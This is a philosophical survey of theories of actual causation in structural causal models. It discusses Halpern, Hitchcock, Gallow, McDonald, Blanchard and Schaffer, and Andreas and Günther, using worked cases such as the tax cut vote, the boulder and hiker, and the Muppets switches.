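Hitchcock, Woodward, and Blanchard and Schaffer, among others, propose that an apt model should represent only serious possibilities. A variable needs at least two values, so if the Queen's watering the plants isn't a serious possibility, no apt model has a variable for whether she watered them, and her failure to water them can't be a cause. The gardener's failure to water them can be a cause, because his watering them is a serious possibility.

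McDonald objects that a realist who uses this condition must say what makes a possibility serious without appealing to anything that depends on minds or language. The obvious candidates are likelihoods and norms. The Queen was very unlikely to water the plants. But suppose the gardener hadn't watered anything for ten years. He was then about as unlikely to water them as she was, and we still think his failure killed them. We get the right answer about him if his watering them was a serious possibility because it was his job. But whether it was his job depends on what people agreed, so what caused the plants to die would depend on that too.

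The realist could drop the condition and treat the two omissions alike. As Hitchcock (2007) notes, Lewis and Schaffer have argued that omissions can be genuine causes, while Helen Beebee has argued that they can't. If Lewis and Schaffer are right, a realist can say that the Queen's omission was a cause too, and that we don't mention it because nobody expected her to water the plants. If Beebee is right, the gardener's omission wasn't a cause either, and he is to blame for some other reason. Neither answer makes causation depend on anyone's job, but each rejects half of what people ordinarily say about the case.

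A realist might prefer to keep the norms and give up mind-independence. Given the gardener's contract, there may still be exactly one correct answer about what killed the plants. McDonald mentions another option, which she finds in Hitchcock's work. We can be realists about the underlying structure (the plants survive if and only if someone waters them) while letting practical interests settle which possibilities are serious, and so which omissions count as actual causes. But this concedes most of the pragmatist's view, since Halpern and Hitchcock already hold that the equations are objective and the choice of variables isn't.

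### Whether the verdict survives more variables

If there is one correct answer about what caused what, we might expect it to stay the same when we describe an episode in more detail. Halpern investigates whether it does for what he calls conservative extensions, which add variables to a model without changing how the old variables behave, whatever values we set them to. The five-variable model of the rocks is a conservative extension of the three-variable one. A model that gives Billy's throw a new way to break the bottle isn't, because it changes the scenario.

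Halpern proves that even conservative extensions of a model can switch a causal verdict back and forth forever. The construction starts with a model in which two events, A and B, both happen but have no connection, so A isn't a cause of B.

1. Add a variable X that is actually 1, and let B fail to happen only if A and X are both 0. The 2005 definition lets us suppose that X is 0. B then depends on A, so A is a cause of B.
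2. Add a variable Y that copies X. If A is 0, B now fails only when X and Y are both 0. If A is 1, B fails when X and Y differ. The 2005 definition requires B to survive when we return some of the changed variables to their actual values. With A at 1, X at 0 and Y back at 1, B doesn't survive, so A is no longer a cause.

We can then add another pair of variables and repeat both steps. If all these models were apt, A would be a cause of B under the existential rule but not under Hall's. Requiring apt models to be stable wouldn't help, because no model in the sequence is stable. The proof shows only that conservative extension doesn't rule out endless variables of this sort, not that real episodes contain them.

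The 2015 definition blocks this construction, since X was actually 1 and we can't suppose otherwise. But its results can also change when we add variables. In the story where Billy waits, Suzy's throw isn't a cause in the two-variable model, but it becomes one when we add Billy's throw.

Halpern finds that the endless switching occurs only if the added variables take abnormal values. If we allow only suppositions that are at least as normal as what actually happened, and make suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. But Suzy's throw isn't a cause in the two-variable model, so it can't become one when we add Billy's. To show that her throw was a cause, we have to suppose that Billy stands idle although Suzy hasn't thrown, which is abnormal given that he was ready to step in. So the rule that stops the switching also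 gives the wrong answer in one of the simplest cases of preemption.

A realist could demand less than complete stability. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, counts two models with different variables as equivalent if they agree on all the "essential" causal information that their shared variables can express. He defines this using causal ancestry and causal sufficiency. On this approach, adding variables may change some causal information as long as it preserves what is essential, but we then need to know which information is essential.

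### Same equations, different causes

An accurate model isn't necessarily apt, because one model can be accurate of two situations in which we make opposite causal judgments. McDonald calls such situations structural isomorphs. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, gives an example pair, building on Hall's work.

In one story, a tax cut needs one more vote. Donors have paid both Sammy and Tammy to support it, but Tammy's constituents dislike it, so she will vote for it only if her vote is needed. Sammy votes yes and Tammy votes no. In the other story, a boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, jumps aside and survives. We can describe both stories with the same five variables.

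| Variable | Tax cut: 1 means | Boulder: 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| A | Donors pay Tammy | No other boulder comes loose |
| C | Donors pay Sammy | This boulder comes loose |
| D | Sammy votes yes | The hiker jumps aside |
| B | Tammy votes yes | The hiker's path is clear |
| E | The tax cut passes | The hiker survives |

In both stories A and C are 1, and the equations are:

- D = C
- B = A ∧ ¬C
- E = B ∨ D

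So D is 1, B is 0 and E is 1. If we hold B at 0 and set C to 0, D and E become 0, so C is a cause of E under the 2015 definition. This is right for the tax cut, since paying Sammy got it passed. But it also means that the boulder's coming loose caused the hiker to survive, which seems absurd, since the boulder created the danger that it then alerted him to escape.

Since the equations and values are the same, a definition that uses nothing else must give the same verdict in both stories. Hall, Hitchcock and others therefore add a distinction between default and deviant values. A tax cut's passing is deviant because it requires someone to act, while a hiker's survival is the default because he goes on living unless something happens to him. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule about normal suppositions shows how this distinction could help. For the tax cut, we suppose that donors don't pay Sammy and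 that neither politician votes yes, which is at least as normal as what happened. For the boulder, we suppose that something bears down on the hiker although no boulder has come loose, and that he dies. That is hard to regard as normal, so the boulder's fall isn't a cause of his survival.

Gallow says that a theory of this kind is incomplete without an independent account of which values are default. He works with diagrams of idealised neurons, where defaults are easy to identify because a neuron stays dormant unless another one stimulates it. They are harder to identify outside the diagrams. He suggests, for instance, that your death may be the default if we take for granted that your food is poisoned. His later theory, in *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023), still relies on a prior distinction between default and deviant states.

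McDonald argues that defaults raise the same problem as serious possibilities. Halpern and Hitchcock allow defaults to reflect moral obligations, social conventions, typicality and statistical frequency. These can conflict, so someone would have to decide which of them matter and how to weigh them. And if conventions help determine what causes what, causation isn't independent of minds. Halpern himself wonders whether we would judge a poisoning case differently in a world where poisoning was common or accepted.

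### Repairing the model without norms

Blanchard and Schaffer, in "Cause without Default" (2017), argue that we don't need defaults, because the trouble comes from models that leave out too much. In one of their cases, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a king's coffee. The king's bodyguard, who compulsively adds an antidote every morning, has already done so, and the king survives. If R is the assassin's refraining, T the antidote and K the king's survival, then K = R ∨ T. The equation for two rocks that hit a bottle at the same instant has the same form. It is natural to call both throws causes, but the antidote seems to have done nothing.

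Their remedy is to add a variable N for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, so that N = T ∧ ¬R and K = R ∨ N. Since there was no poison, N is 0, and the king survives without the antidote whichever variables we hold at their actual values. So the antidote isn't a cause. More generally, Blanchard and Schaffer require an apt model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation.

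McDonald agrees with the remedy but thinks the rule leaves unclear which structure is essential, so that in practice we have to consult our judgments about what caused what. In her dissertation, *Actual Causation* (2022), she raises a similar worry about the models philosophers find natural. They may seem natural because they already capture what we understand about the causes, in which case they can't give us independent information about causation.

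Her replacement, Evident Mediation, depends on how a new variable changes the equations. Suppose that only Suzy throws, and we add a variable for her rock's hitting the bottle between her throw and the shattering. The new variable replaces her throw in the equation for the bottle, so it fully mediates between them, and McDonald lets us leave it out. But when we add N to the model of the coffee, R stays in the equation for K alongside N, so N only partially mediates between R and K. Under Evident Mediation, a model is apt only if it includes every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables if added by itself.

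Evident Mediation gives the realist a reason to reject the three-variable model of the rocks besides its result about Billy. If we add BH, for Billy's rock hitting the intact bottle, the equation for the bottle becomes BS = ST ∨ BH. BH partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering, so a model without it is inapt. Evident Mediation also excludes the two-variable model that caused a problem for Hall's rule, in which Billy waits, because Billy's throw is a partial mediator in that case.

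The condition doesn't settle the forest fire case, where either the match or the lightning would have been enough. The verdict there depends on whether "the match starts the fire by itself" is an event distinct from the match, the lightning and the fire. If it isn't, we can keep the three-variable model, where only the pair is a cause. If it is, we must add a variable for it and, by the same reasoning, one for the lightning's starting the fire by itself. The match and the lightning are then each causes. McDonald says nobody has yet made the notion of distinctness precise.

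One might object that no finite model could satisfy Evident Mediation. When a player strikes a cue ball and pots the eight ball, the shot works only because nothing blocks the cue ball and it doesn't explode or dissolve. McDonald replies that if there is nothing on the table to block the ball, nothing blocks it whether or not the player strikes it. Blocking therefore doesn't depend on the strike, so it doesn't mediate. A model would need a variable for blocking only if it already had one for an obstacle. Her reply works, but it makes the aptness of a model depend partly on which variables the modeller has already included.

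It may also be hard to know whether we have missed a partially mediating event. McDonald says that we should look for obvious omissions and check whether the model agrees with our pre-theoretic judgments. She regards this difficulty as a limit on what we can know, since whether the condition holds doesn't depend on our judgments. Still, if we use our judgments to decide which models are apt, those models can't do much to correct our judgments.

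Short circuits like the boulder are the hardest cases for her approach. McDonald discusses one that Blanchard and Schaffer also use. A bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the king's coffee. The assassin is obliged to poison the coffee but doesn't want to kill the king, so she adds the poison only because she has seen the antidote go in. The king survives. If T is the antidote going in, R is the assassin refraining from poisoning the coffee, and K is the king surviving, then R = ¬T and K = T ∨ R, as in the story where Billy waits. Adding a variable for neutralisation makes the equations different, but the antidote still comes out as a cause, because if we hold R at its actual value of 0 and remove the antidote, the king dies.

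Blanchard and Schaffer suggest that we might now need a better definition of causation, since the two stories no longer share a model. McDonald is inclined to accept the verdict. She argues that Bodyguard put in enough of the right antidote to neutralise the poison, and that we may resist calling this a cause because we don't want to praise him for removing a threat he had created. This is plausible for the antidote, which did neutralise the poison, but less so for the boulder, which only endangered the hiker. McDonald acknowledges that theories with default values do better for anyone who insists that such events aren't causes, and says this seems to be the only reason to prefer Gallow's theory to hers.

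## The realist reply that all correct models must agree

Gallow's theory has another attraction for a realist. The existential rule makes it hard to show that something isn't a cause, and Hall's rule makes it hard to show that something is. If all correct models agreed, one correct model would be enough to show either. Gallow argued for a theory on which all correct models agree in a 2018 draft, and published it in 2021 with a somewhat different definition.

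The draft calls the property Model Invariance. If two correct models both contain the variables C and E, then C's value is a cause of E's value in one model if and only if it is in the other. The principle doesn't apply to a model that omits C or E, so a fire report that omits oxygen doesn't conflict with one that includes it.

How strong this requirement is depends on which models are correct. A model in which someone's umbrella determines whether it rains is incorrect, because it gets the direction of influence backwards. But a correct model can leave out relevant factors. We can correctly model a match as lighting if and only if someone strikes it, although the match also needs oxygen. Gallow therefore adds two principles about which variables we can remove from a correct model without making it incorrect.

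### Which variables we can remove

According to Exogenous Reduction, a correct model stays correct when we remove an inessential exogenous variable. A variable is exogenous if it has no equation in the model. In Gallow's models, unlike Halpern's, such variables can be causes. We remove one by writing its actual value into every equation that contains it. The variable is inessential if every equation can still yield every value of the variable it determines afterwards.

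Suppose neuron E fires exactly when neuron A fires and neuron C doesn't, so that E = A ∧ ¬C. If A fires and C doesn't, we can replace C with its actual value, 0, and the equation becomes E = A. This can still yield both 1 and 0, so C is inessential. If C fires, replacing it with 1 gives E = A ∧ ¬1, which is 0 whatever A does. This equation wrongly implies that A makes no difference to E, so C is essential. Whether we can leave out a variable therefore depends on its actual value.

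Gallow's reason for the rule is that an equation should specify when its variable would take each of its values. The rule also solves the problem that the story where Billy waits posed for Hall's rule. The two-variable model's equation, BS = 1, is true but can't yield 0, so the model isn't correct and we can ignore it when applying Hall's rule.

Endogenous Reduction covers variables that lie between a cause and its effect, such as whether current is flowing between a light switch and a bulb. A variable is a parent of another, its child, if it appears in the other's equation. A variable is interpolated if it has one parent and at most one child, and its parent isn't also a parent of that child. To remove it, we replace it in its child's equation with the right-hand side of its own. An interpolated variable is inessential if every remaining equation can still yield every value of its variable,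 and the smaller model is then correct too.

The restriction to interpolated variables matters in the tax cut story. C and A stand for the payments to Sammy and Tammy, D and B for their votes, and E for the result, with D = C, B = A ∧ ¬C and E = B ∨ D. We can remove D, since it has one parent and one child, which leaves E = B ∨ C. If we also removed B, we would get E = (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ C, which simplifies to E = A ∨ C. The two payments would then play symmetrical roles, although only Sammy's got the tax cut passed. Gallow concludes that this model is incorrect, because it implies that the payments affect the result along separate paths. His principles don't allow us to remove B, since it has two parents.

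Likewise, we can't get the small model of the rocks, BS = ST ∨ BT, from the five-variable model by removing inessential variables, because BH, the variable for Billy's rock hitting the intact bottle, depends on both BT and SH. This gives a realist some reason to reject the small model, but the reason isn't fully independent of our judgments about causes. Gallow supports the restriction partly by pointing out that Sammy's payment was a cause and Tammy's wasn't.

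### The tax cut with fewer variables

Gallow says in a draft that no existing theory based on causal models satisfies all three principles. The tax cut example shows why. The table applies Halpern's 2015 definition to three models of the vote, with A and C both equal to 1.

| Model | Equations | Is the payment to Sammy a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | D = C, B = A ∧ ¬C, E = B ∨ D | Yes, if we hold B at 0 |
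| Without A | D = C, B = ¬C, E = B ∨ D | Yes, if we hold B at 0 |
| Without A and B | D = C, E = ¬C ∨ D | No |

To remove A, we replace it with 1 in the equation for B, which gives B = ¬C. Every equation can still yield both values, so A is inessential. B now has one parent, C, and one child, E, and C doesn't appear in E's equation, so B is interpolated. Replacing B with ¬C in E's equation gives E = ¬C ∨ D. This is 0 when C is 1 and D is 0, and 1 otherwise, so it can also yield both values, and B is inessential.

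In the last model, setting C to 0 makes ¬C equal to 1, so the tax cut passes whatever D is. Freezing D at its actual value doesn't change this, and the model has no other variable to freeze. The payment isn't part of a larger cause either, because Sammy's vote passes the but-for test by itself. Halpern's definition gave the right answer in the larger models only because they had a variable for Tammy's vote that we could hold at "no".

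Halpern can accept this, since he expects verdicts to depend on the model. But the example counts against a proposal he and Hitchcock make in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, that adding variables won't change what causes what unless it changes the model's "topology", which they explain by counting paths. Adding a small brush fire between a match and a forest fire still leaves two paths into the forest fire. Adding SH and BH to the small rock model turns two paths into three. In the tax cut example, two paths run from C to E with or without B, one through Sammy's vote and one not, yet including B changes the verdict.

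Lewis's method has a different weakness. It finds a chain of dependence from the payment to Sammy's vote and from that vote to the tax cut, so the model must include Sammy's vote but not Tammy's. If we remove D, Sammy's vote, from the five-variable model, no event is left between the payment and the tax cut, and the tax cut doesn't depend on the payment, since Tammy would have voted yes.

### Building the theory

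Gallow keeps Lewis's idea of a chain but changes what counts as a link. In the model without D, E = B ∨ C, where B is 0 and C is 1. If we ignore where B comes from and change only C to 0, E becomes 0, so Gallow says that E locally depends on C. E doesn't depend on C in the whole model, because changing C to 0 would make B 1. Local dependence makes the payment a cause even when the model omits Sammy's vote.

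When the model includes Sammy's vote, we can chain the local dependences together, and this keeps the payment a cause in the smallest model in the table. D depends on C because D = C. E locally depends on D because E = ¬C ∨ D, C and D are both 1, and changing D to 0 while leaving C at 1 makes E 0. The chain runs from the payment through Sammy's vote to the tax cut and never uses Tammy's vote. However, we suppose C to be 0 when we work out D but leave it at 1 when we work out E, which causes trouble later.

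A chain of local dependence isn't sufficient for causation. A dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. He used his left hand rather than his right because of the bite, and the taxi stopped because he hailed it with his left hand rather than not at all. But the bite didn't cause the taxi to stop. Gallow excludes such chains by requiring each link to start from the contrast at which the last one ended. Here the contrast changes from using the right hand to not hailing.

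Matching contrasts don't help with Chris, who smokes, gets cancer, has chemotherapy and survives. Each step depends on the one before, but smoking didn't cause him to survive. As with the hiker and the boulder, the trouble is that the final event is the default, so Gallow requires that the cause and the effect both be deviant, with default contrasts. Gallow also gives a reason in the draft for applying this requirement only to the two ends of the chain. In the boulder case, we can remove any of the variables between the boulder and the hiker's survival if we do it in the right order. If the verdict depended on whether one of those variables was deviant, it could change when we removed that variable.

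Gallow adds a condition to handle switches. Suppose a signal from neuron A can reach E by two routes. If neuron C is dormant, the signal travels through F and D. If C fires, it keeps F dormant, and the signal travels through B instead. The equations are F = A ∧ ¬C, D = F, B = A ∧ ¬F and E = B ∨ D, and A and C both fire. E locally depends on B, B depends on F's being dormant, and F is dormant because C fired. C and E are both deviant, but C only determined the route, and E would have fired anyway. Another path leaves this chain at F and rejoins it at E, so Gallow calls F a departure variable and E a return variable. He requires both kinds of variable to be deviant. F is dormant, and so not deviant, which means the chain doesn't count. In the tax cut, the chain through Sammy's vote does count, because its departure variable, C, and its return variable, E, are both deviant.

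The published definition, as Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, report it, puts these pieces together and allows several causes at once. A network from a set of variables X to a variable E consists of paths that lead from each member of X to E. A network is causal if we can assign a contrast value to each of its variables so that:

- (a) E's contrast differs from its actual value;
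- (b) the value of each variable in the network outside X, rather than its contrast, locally depends on the values of its parents within the network, rather than on their contrasts;
- (c) every departure variable and return variable has a value more deviant than its contrast.

Each value in X is a cause of E's value if there is a minimal causal network from X to E that gives E and the members of X contrasts that are more default than their values. A network is minimal if no smaller network within it is causal.

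We need sets of causes for overdetermination, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same instant. Neither throw forms a causal network by itself, but the pair does. In another of Gallow's cases, three legislators vote for a pay rise that needs two votes. Changing one vote makes no difference, but changing any two defeats the proposal, so each legislator belongs to such a pair.

In the draft, Gallow was inclined to say that the two throws caused the breakage together and that neither did individually, but he left readers free to disagree. Andreas and Günther observe that the published definition makes each throw a cause without qualification. They add that if an effect needs both of two events, each event is a cause by itself under the definition but the pair isn't, because the network with both isn't minimal. So the sets don't mark what we would ordinarily call joint causes. The verdicts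 are reasonable, but they don't fit Gallow's stated motive for the sets.

### Verdicts that invariance forces

Some of the theory's conditions look looser than they need to be. If a cause passes deviance on to its effect, we might expect every event along the way to be deviant. Gallow calls this kind of causation production. He says that people rarely disagree about causes that produce their effects, and that production seems to lie at the heart of our concept of causation. He rejects it as a definition of causation because whether one event produces another can differ between correct models.

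One of his later examples shows why. Dalton disables a museum's alarm, and James steals the jewels. The alarm would have sounded if Dalton hadn't disabled it, and James would have failed if it had sounded. In a model that includes the alarm, Dalton's act doesn't produce the theft, because a silent alarm is a default state. But the alarm variable has one parent and one child, so we can remove it. The remaining model contains only Dalton's act and the theft, both deviant, and there the act does produce the theft. A theory that obeys the reduction principles must treat the two models alike, and Gallow counts Dalton's act as a cause in both.

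This is less odd than it may sound. Schaffer has argued that many ordinary cases of production, such as shooting someone by pulling a trigger, work the same way as the alarm when we look closely at the mechanism. If so, we would have to check the inside of the gun before calling the shooter a cause of the death. Gallow thinks this kind of detail is irrelevant to how we blame and explain.

The draft proves that its version of the theory is invariant. Suppose V lies on a causal path between its parent and its child. Changing the parent changes V, which changes the child. If we substitute V's equation into the child's, the same change in the parent has the same effect on the child, so a shorter causal path remains. The proof also has to show that removing V can't create a causal path where there wasn't one. It needs the condition on departure and return variables for cases in which the parent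 also reaches the child by another route.

### What the proof doesn't cover

Model Invariance is the claim that any two correct models agree, but the proof covers only pairs in which one model results from removing inessential variables from the other. It doesn't show that two correct models agree when neither reduces to the other, and some of the hardest cases are of this kind.

In the forest fire case, either the match or the lightning would have been enough to start the fire. Gallow's theory treats the two alike in the three-variable model. If we add only a variable B, for the match starting the fire alone, the theory counts the lightning as a cause but not the match, as Halpern's definition does. B has two parents, so the reduction principles don't apply to it. To keep Model Invariance, Gallow would have to say that one of the models is incorrect. He could reject the smaller one for the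 reason he gave in the tax cut case, that it puts two events on separate paths when one actually cuts off the other. But whether the lightning cut anything off depends on whether B stands for a distinct event, a question that Evident Mediation also left open.

Halpern has an example of the same sort, in which two events together are a cause of WIN = 1 in one model but stop being a cause when he adds the variable D″ = D ∧ ¬A. The reduction principles don't apply to D″, which also has two parents, or to the alarm-failure variable in the Utrecht fish doorbell, which depends on the public and the operator. They also concern only the removal of variables, so they don't compare a model with one that divides a variable's values more finely, or with one that replaces a variable, as when Hall replaced Alice's report with a variable for whether it agreed with David's.

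The principles also don't establish that the model we start from is correct, since they only let us infer that a smaller model is correct from the correctness of a larger one. Gallow assumes that a model with one variable for each neuron is correct, which is reasonable for a diagram whose parts he has stipulated. A fire or a car crash has no stipulated parts, so we need another reason to trust the largest model. Gallow's account of what makes an equation true is relevant, but it concerns equations whose variables we have already chosen.

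A model also specifies which values are default, and removing variables does not change the defaults of those that remain. Two people who agree on every equation could still disagree about which values are default, and the theory would then give them different verdicts without violating invariance. In a case like the gardener's, where a neighbour breaks a promise to water a plant, Gallow assumes in the draft that breaking a promise is deviant, and so relies on the sort of norm that McDonald thinks a realist should resist.

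### The case that changed Gallow's mind

In *How to trace a causal process*, Gallow gives up invariance under the removal of interpolated variables. He now thinks it "too strong" because of two stories about Muppets characters.

Fozzie Bear and Crazy Harry each have a switch. If the switches end up aligned, they win a million dollars together, and if not, an explosion burns the money. The switches start misaligned. Fozzie wants the money and flips his. Harry, who wants the explosion, sees this and flips his too, so the money burns. Let F be 1 if Fozzie flips his switch, H be 1 if Harry flips his, and I be 1 if the money burns. Then F = 1, H = F, and I is 1 exactly when F and H have the same value.

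Under the 2021 theory, Fozzie's flip is a cause of the money burning. H depends on F, and the variable I locally depends on H, because the money survives if we leave F at 1 and change H to 0. The chain departs at F and returns at I, and both are deviant. But Fozzie's flip made no difference to the outcome, because if he had left his switch alone, Harry would have left his alone too, and the money would still have burned.

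In the other story, Kermit the Frog and Miss Piggy each have a switch that arms a bomb. If exactly one bomb is armed, it burns the money. If both are armed, neither goes off. Kermit flips his switch, and Miss Piggy, who would have flipped hers if he hadn't, does nothing. Kermit's act is plainly a cause, and Miss Piggy was only a backup. Let F represent whether Kermit flips his switch, H whether his bomb is armed, P whether hers is armed, and I whether the money burns. Then H = F and P = ¬F. P is interpolated because its only parent, F, doesn't appear in I's equation. If we replace P with ¬F in that equation, the money burns exactly when H and F have the same value. This is Fozzie's model, and corresponding values in the two models seem to have the same default or deviant status.

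A theory that obeys the principle must therefore treat Fozzie and Kermit alike. Gallow argues that their intentions don't explain why we judge them differently. Only Kermit wanted the money to burn, but if he had flipped the switch in the false belief that it would disarm his bomb, he would still have caused the fire, though by accident. And if Fozzie had wanted the explosion but misunderstood the rules, his flip would still have achieved nothing. So Gallow rejects the principle.

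His replacement traces consequences outward from the cause. At each variable, we change all the parents already in the process at once, instead of one at a time. We must include every deviant consequence, but we can leave out default ones. If we include a default consequence, we must also include everything that follows from it until those consequences converge on a single one. Harry's flip is deviant, so we must include it. To test whether the burning follows, we therefore change both F and H to 0. The money still burns, so Fozzie's flip isn't a cause. Miss Piggy's unarmed bomb is a default state, so we can leave it out. Changing only Kermit's bomb saves the money, so Kermit's flip is a cause.

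Under these rules, the payment to Sammy in the tax cut example is a cause as long as the model contains Tammy's vote, because her "no" is a default that we can leave out of the process. If we remove A and B, the equation is E = ¬C ∨ D, and both C and D are in the process. Changing both to 0 leaves E at 1, so the payment is no longer a cause. The later theory therefore changes its verdict at the same point as Halpern's definition, in the example that made the 2021 theory look attractive.

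Gallow keeps a weaker form of agreement between models. Adding an interpolated variable can reveal a cause that the smaller model missed, but never turns a cause into a non-cause. Adding or removing a variable without parents also leaves the causal relations among the others unchanged. This suits the existential rule, because interpolating more variables won't overturn a finding that something is a cause, though a finding that it isn't a cause may only reflect a missing variable. A realist who wanted one model to settle both kinds of finding has to give up on settling the negative ones, or else accept that Fozzie burned the money.

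### Andreas and Günther's objections

Andreas and Günther regard Gallow's 2021 theory as the strongest rival to their own. Their "epochetic" analysis uses what they call agnostic states, which leave open whether the cause and the effect happened. Their main objection to Gallow's theory is that causes don't really transmit deviance in it.

Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and somebody catches the rock. The bottle would have broken without the catch, so the catch seems to have caused its survival. But survival is a default state, and on Gallow's 2021 theory default states have no causes. Gallow offers variants of the theory. If we drop the requirement that causes and effects be deviant, the catch is a cause, but so is every omission and every setting of a switch that only chooses a route. If we require only causes to be deviant, as Andreas and Günther would prefer, the catch is a cause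 but transmits no deviance, because the bottle just stays whole. Andreas and Günther conclude that Gallow must give up either causation by prevention or the idea that causation is the transmission of deviance.

Gallow's draft mentions, as a way out, that a default might depend on the circumstances. With a rock already in the air, breaking could be what the bottle does if left alone, and surviving would be the departure from the default. Andreas and Günther suggest something similar. If we leave open whether anyone catches the rock, we expect the bottle to break, so its survival is deviant relative to that state. A realist can accept the word "expect", since the expectation follows from the equations. But the default then depends on what we choose to leave open.

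They also object to how Gallow's account handles railway switches. If flipping the lever is deviant, it counts as a cause of the train's arrival, although the train would have arrived by the other track. If it isn't deviant, it can't cause anything, not even the train's being on the right-hand track. Gallow's later rules avoid this when neither position of the switch is the default. In his example, a switch sends current down either the left wire or the right wire to the same light. We have to trace both consequences, the left wire being live and the right one being dead, and changing both leaves the light on. So the switch's position causes current to flow through the left wire but doesn't cause the light to be on.

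An uneven switch is harder. Paula normally drives through a tunnel to cross a mountain range, but the tunnel is closed, so she takes the pass. The closure caused her to take the pass, but surely not to cross the mountains. Andreas and Günther point out that the 2021 theory makes it a cause of both. Under the later rules, the answer depends on whether her not using the tunnel is a default or deviant. If it is a default, because not driving somewhere is doing nothing, we can leave it out of the model, and the closure caused her to cross. If it is deviant, because she normally uses the tunnel, we must include it, and the closure didn't cause her to cross. Gallow's rough test is whether it feels natural to say that nothing happened, and it could go either way here.

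The strength of these objections doesn't depend on whether the epochetic analysis is right, but the comparison with it does. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) examines seven definitions of causation that Andreas and Günther have published since 2020. To apply the latest, we leave open whether the two events happened, then suppose that the first did and check whether the second follows. Andreas and Günther present this as an alternative to counterfactual theories. Beckers proves that it is equivalent to one of their earlier definitions, which they classified as a regularity theory, and to a definition based on what would have happened without the cause. So if it handles examples better than Gallow's theory, that can't be because it avoids counterfactuals.

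Beckers also finds that they have changed their minds about what distinguishes a simple switch from a preempted backup. Earlier they said that the structure of the case was enough, and criticised other theories for failing to separate the two that way. Their recent definitions separate them by which events are deviant, as Gallow does. They can therefore no longer make one of their standard criticisms of rival theories, but the example of Paula's tunnel is unaffected, because it needs only the judgment that the closure didn't cause her to cross.

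Andreas and Günther also discuss a case from Schaffer. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!", and the corporal charges. The major's orders trump the sergeant's, so the major's order seems to be the only cause. Andreas and Günther write the equation as E = C ∨ (A ∧ ¬C), where C is the major's order and A the sergeant's. This is logically equivalent to E = C ∨ A, the equation for two simultaneous rocks, so Gallow's theory, like every other theory based only on which inputs yield which outputs, must treat the two orders alike. Andreas and Günther can distinguish them without adding variables because their analysis takes account of how we write the equation. This is hard for a realist to accept, since it makes verdicts depend on a choice between equivalent formulas as well as on the choice of variables. Beckers notes a related oddity in their framework. If we add the clause C ∨ ¬C, which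 is always true, to every equation, every variable becomes a descendant of C, although nothing about the world has changed.

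## The view that causation is relative but independent of minds

Gallow tried to make causal verdicts independent of the choice of model and later gave up part of that aim. McDonald accepts that causation is relative but denies that this makes it depend on us. On her view, which she calls causal relativism, one event causes another only relative to a modal profile, which specifies what we hold fixed about a situation and what we let vary. She reaches this view by asking what it takes for a causal model to be accurate.

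### Two lamps and a pigeon

A switch turns on one lamp when it is up and another when it is down. A model could have one variable for which lamp is on, or a separate variable for each lamp. Realists already accept that the values of a variable must exclude one another and that different variables must stand for distinct things.

There is only so much copper wire, and the switch moves it to close one lamp's circuit or the other's. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, the lamps can't both be on, and the wire's absence from one circuit just means that it is in the other. The events of the two lamps being on are then not distinct, so they must share a variable. But there could have been more wire. If we allow for that, both lamps could have been on, so they need separate variables. What actually happened is the same in both cases, yet each profile of possibilities rules out the model that the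 other requires.

This can change a causal verdict, as it did for the lever that sends a train down one of two tracks. Suppose that both lamps light the same room and the switch is up. If one of the lamps must be on, the switch's position didn't cause the room to be lit. If both could have been off, we can hold the second lamp at "off" and move the switch down. The room goes dark, so the switch's position was a cause of its being lit.

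McDonald's other example is Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. Alice lives in the yard of a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. A variable for the chip's colour with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" covers every possibility if we hold fixed what the factory makes, but not if the chip could have been any physically possible colour.

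The truth of an equation can also depend on the profile. Let X be 1 if the chip is red and 0 if it isn't, let Y be 1 if Alice pecks and 0 if she doesn't, and let Y = X. This model implies that Alice wouldn't peck if the chip weren't red, which is true on either profile, because everything scarlet is red. It also implies that she would peck if the chip were red. That is true if we hold the factory fixed, since its only red chips are scarlet, but false if the chip could have been crimson. So the same model, with the same interpretation, accurately describes the same situation on one profile but not on the other.

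Lewis would have disputed this last step. On his account, a counterfactual whose two parts are both actually true is itself true, because no world is more similar to ours than our own. The chip was red and Alice did peck, so "if the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true even if the chip could have been crimson. The argument needs the conditional to cover every permissible way of making the chip red, which is how McDonald interprets it in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*. On that reading, "red" has the same defect as "total cholesterol", since what happens depends on which shade of red or which kind of cholesterol we get. Her points about the lamps and the range of colours don't need this reading.

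Philosophers usually use "modal profile" for everything that is possible for a thing, but McDonald uses it for only part of this. We can think of a profile as a set of possible worlds, each containing some version of the situation, and specify it by listing the features we hold fixed. Lewis and Stalnaker already evaluated counterfactuals by looking at only some of the worlds in which the antecedent is true. McDonald adds that models need such a restriction too, whether or not their equations stand for counterfactuals. She leaves open exactly when a different course of events counts as a version of the same situation, but assumes a fairly permissive answer.

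### What follows if one apt model is enough

The existential rule, on which something is a cause if it is one in at least one apt model, now gives strange results. The model with Y = X is accurate if we hold the factory fixed, and in it the chip's being red causes Alice to peck, so by the rule it is a cause of the peck without qualification. But red seems too general to be the cause, since the chip's colour mattered only because it was scarlet.

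McDonald adapts another case from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. The Queen goes out and asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant. He agrees but eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15, the tearoom has biscuits only during the same period, and the walk between them takes at least twenty minutes. If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, we can use a single variable with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters plant". The plant wilts on the first value and thrives on the second, so by the existential rule the Prince's eating biscuits caused it to wilt. If the biscuits also gave him a stomachache, then in a similar model his failure to water the plant is a cause of the stomachache.

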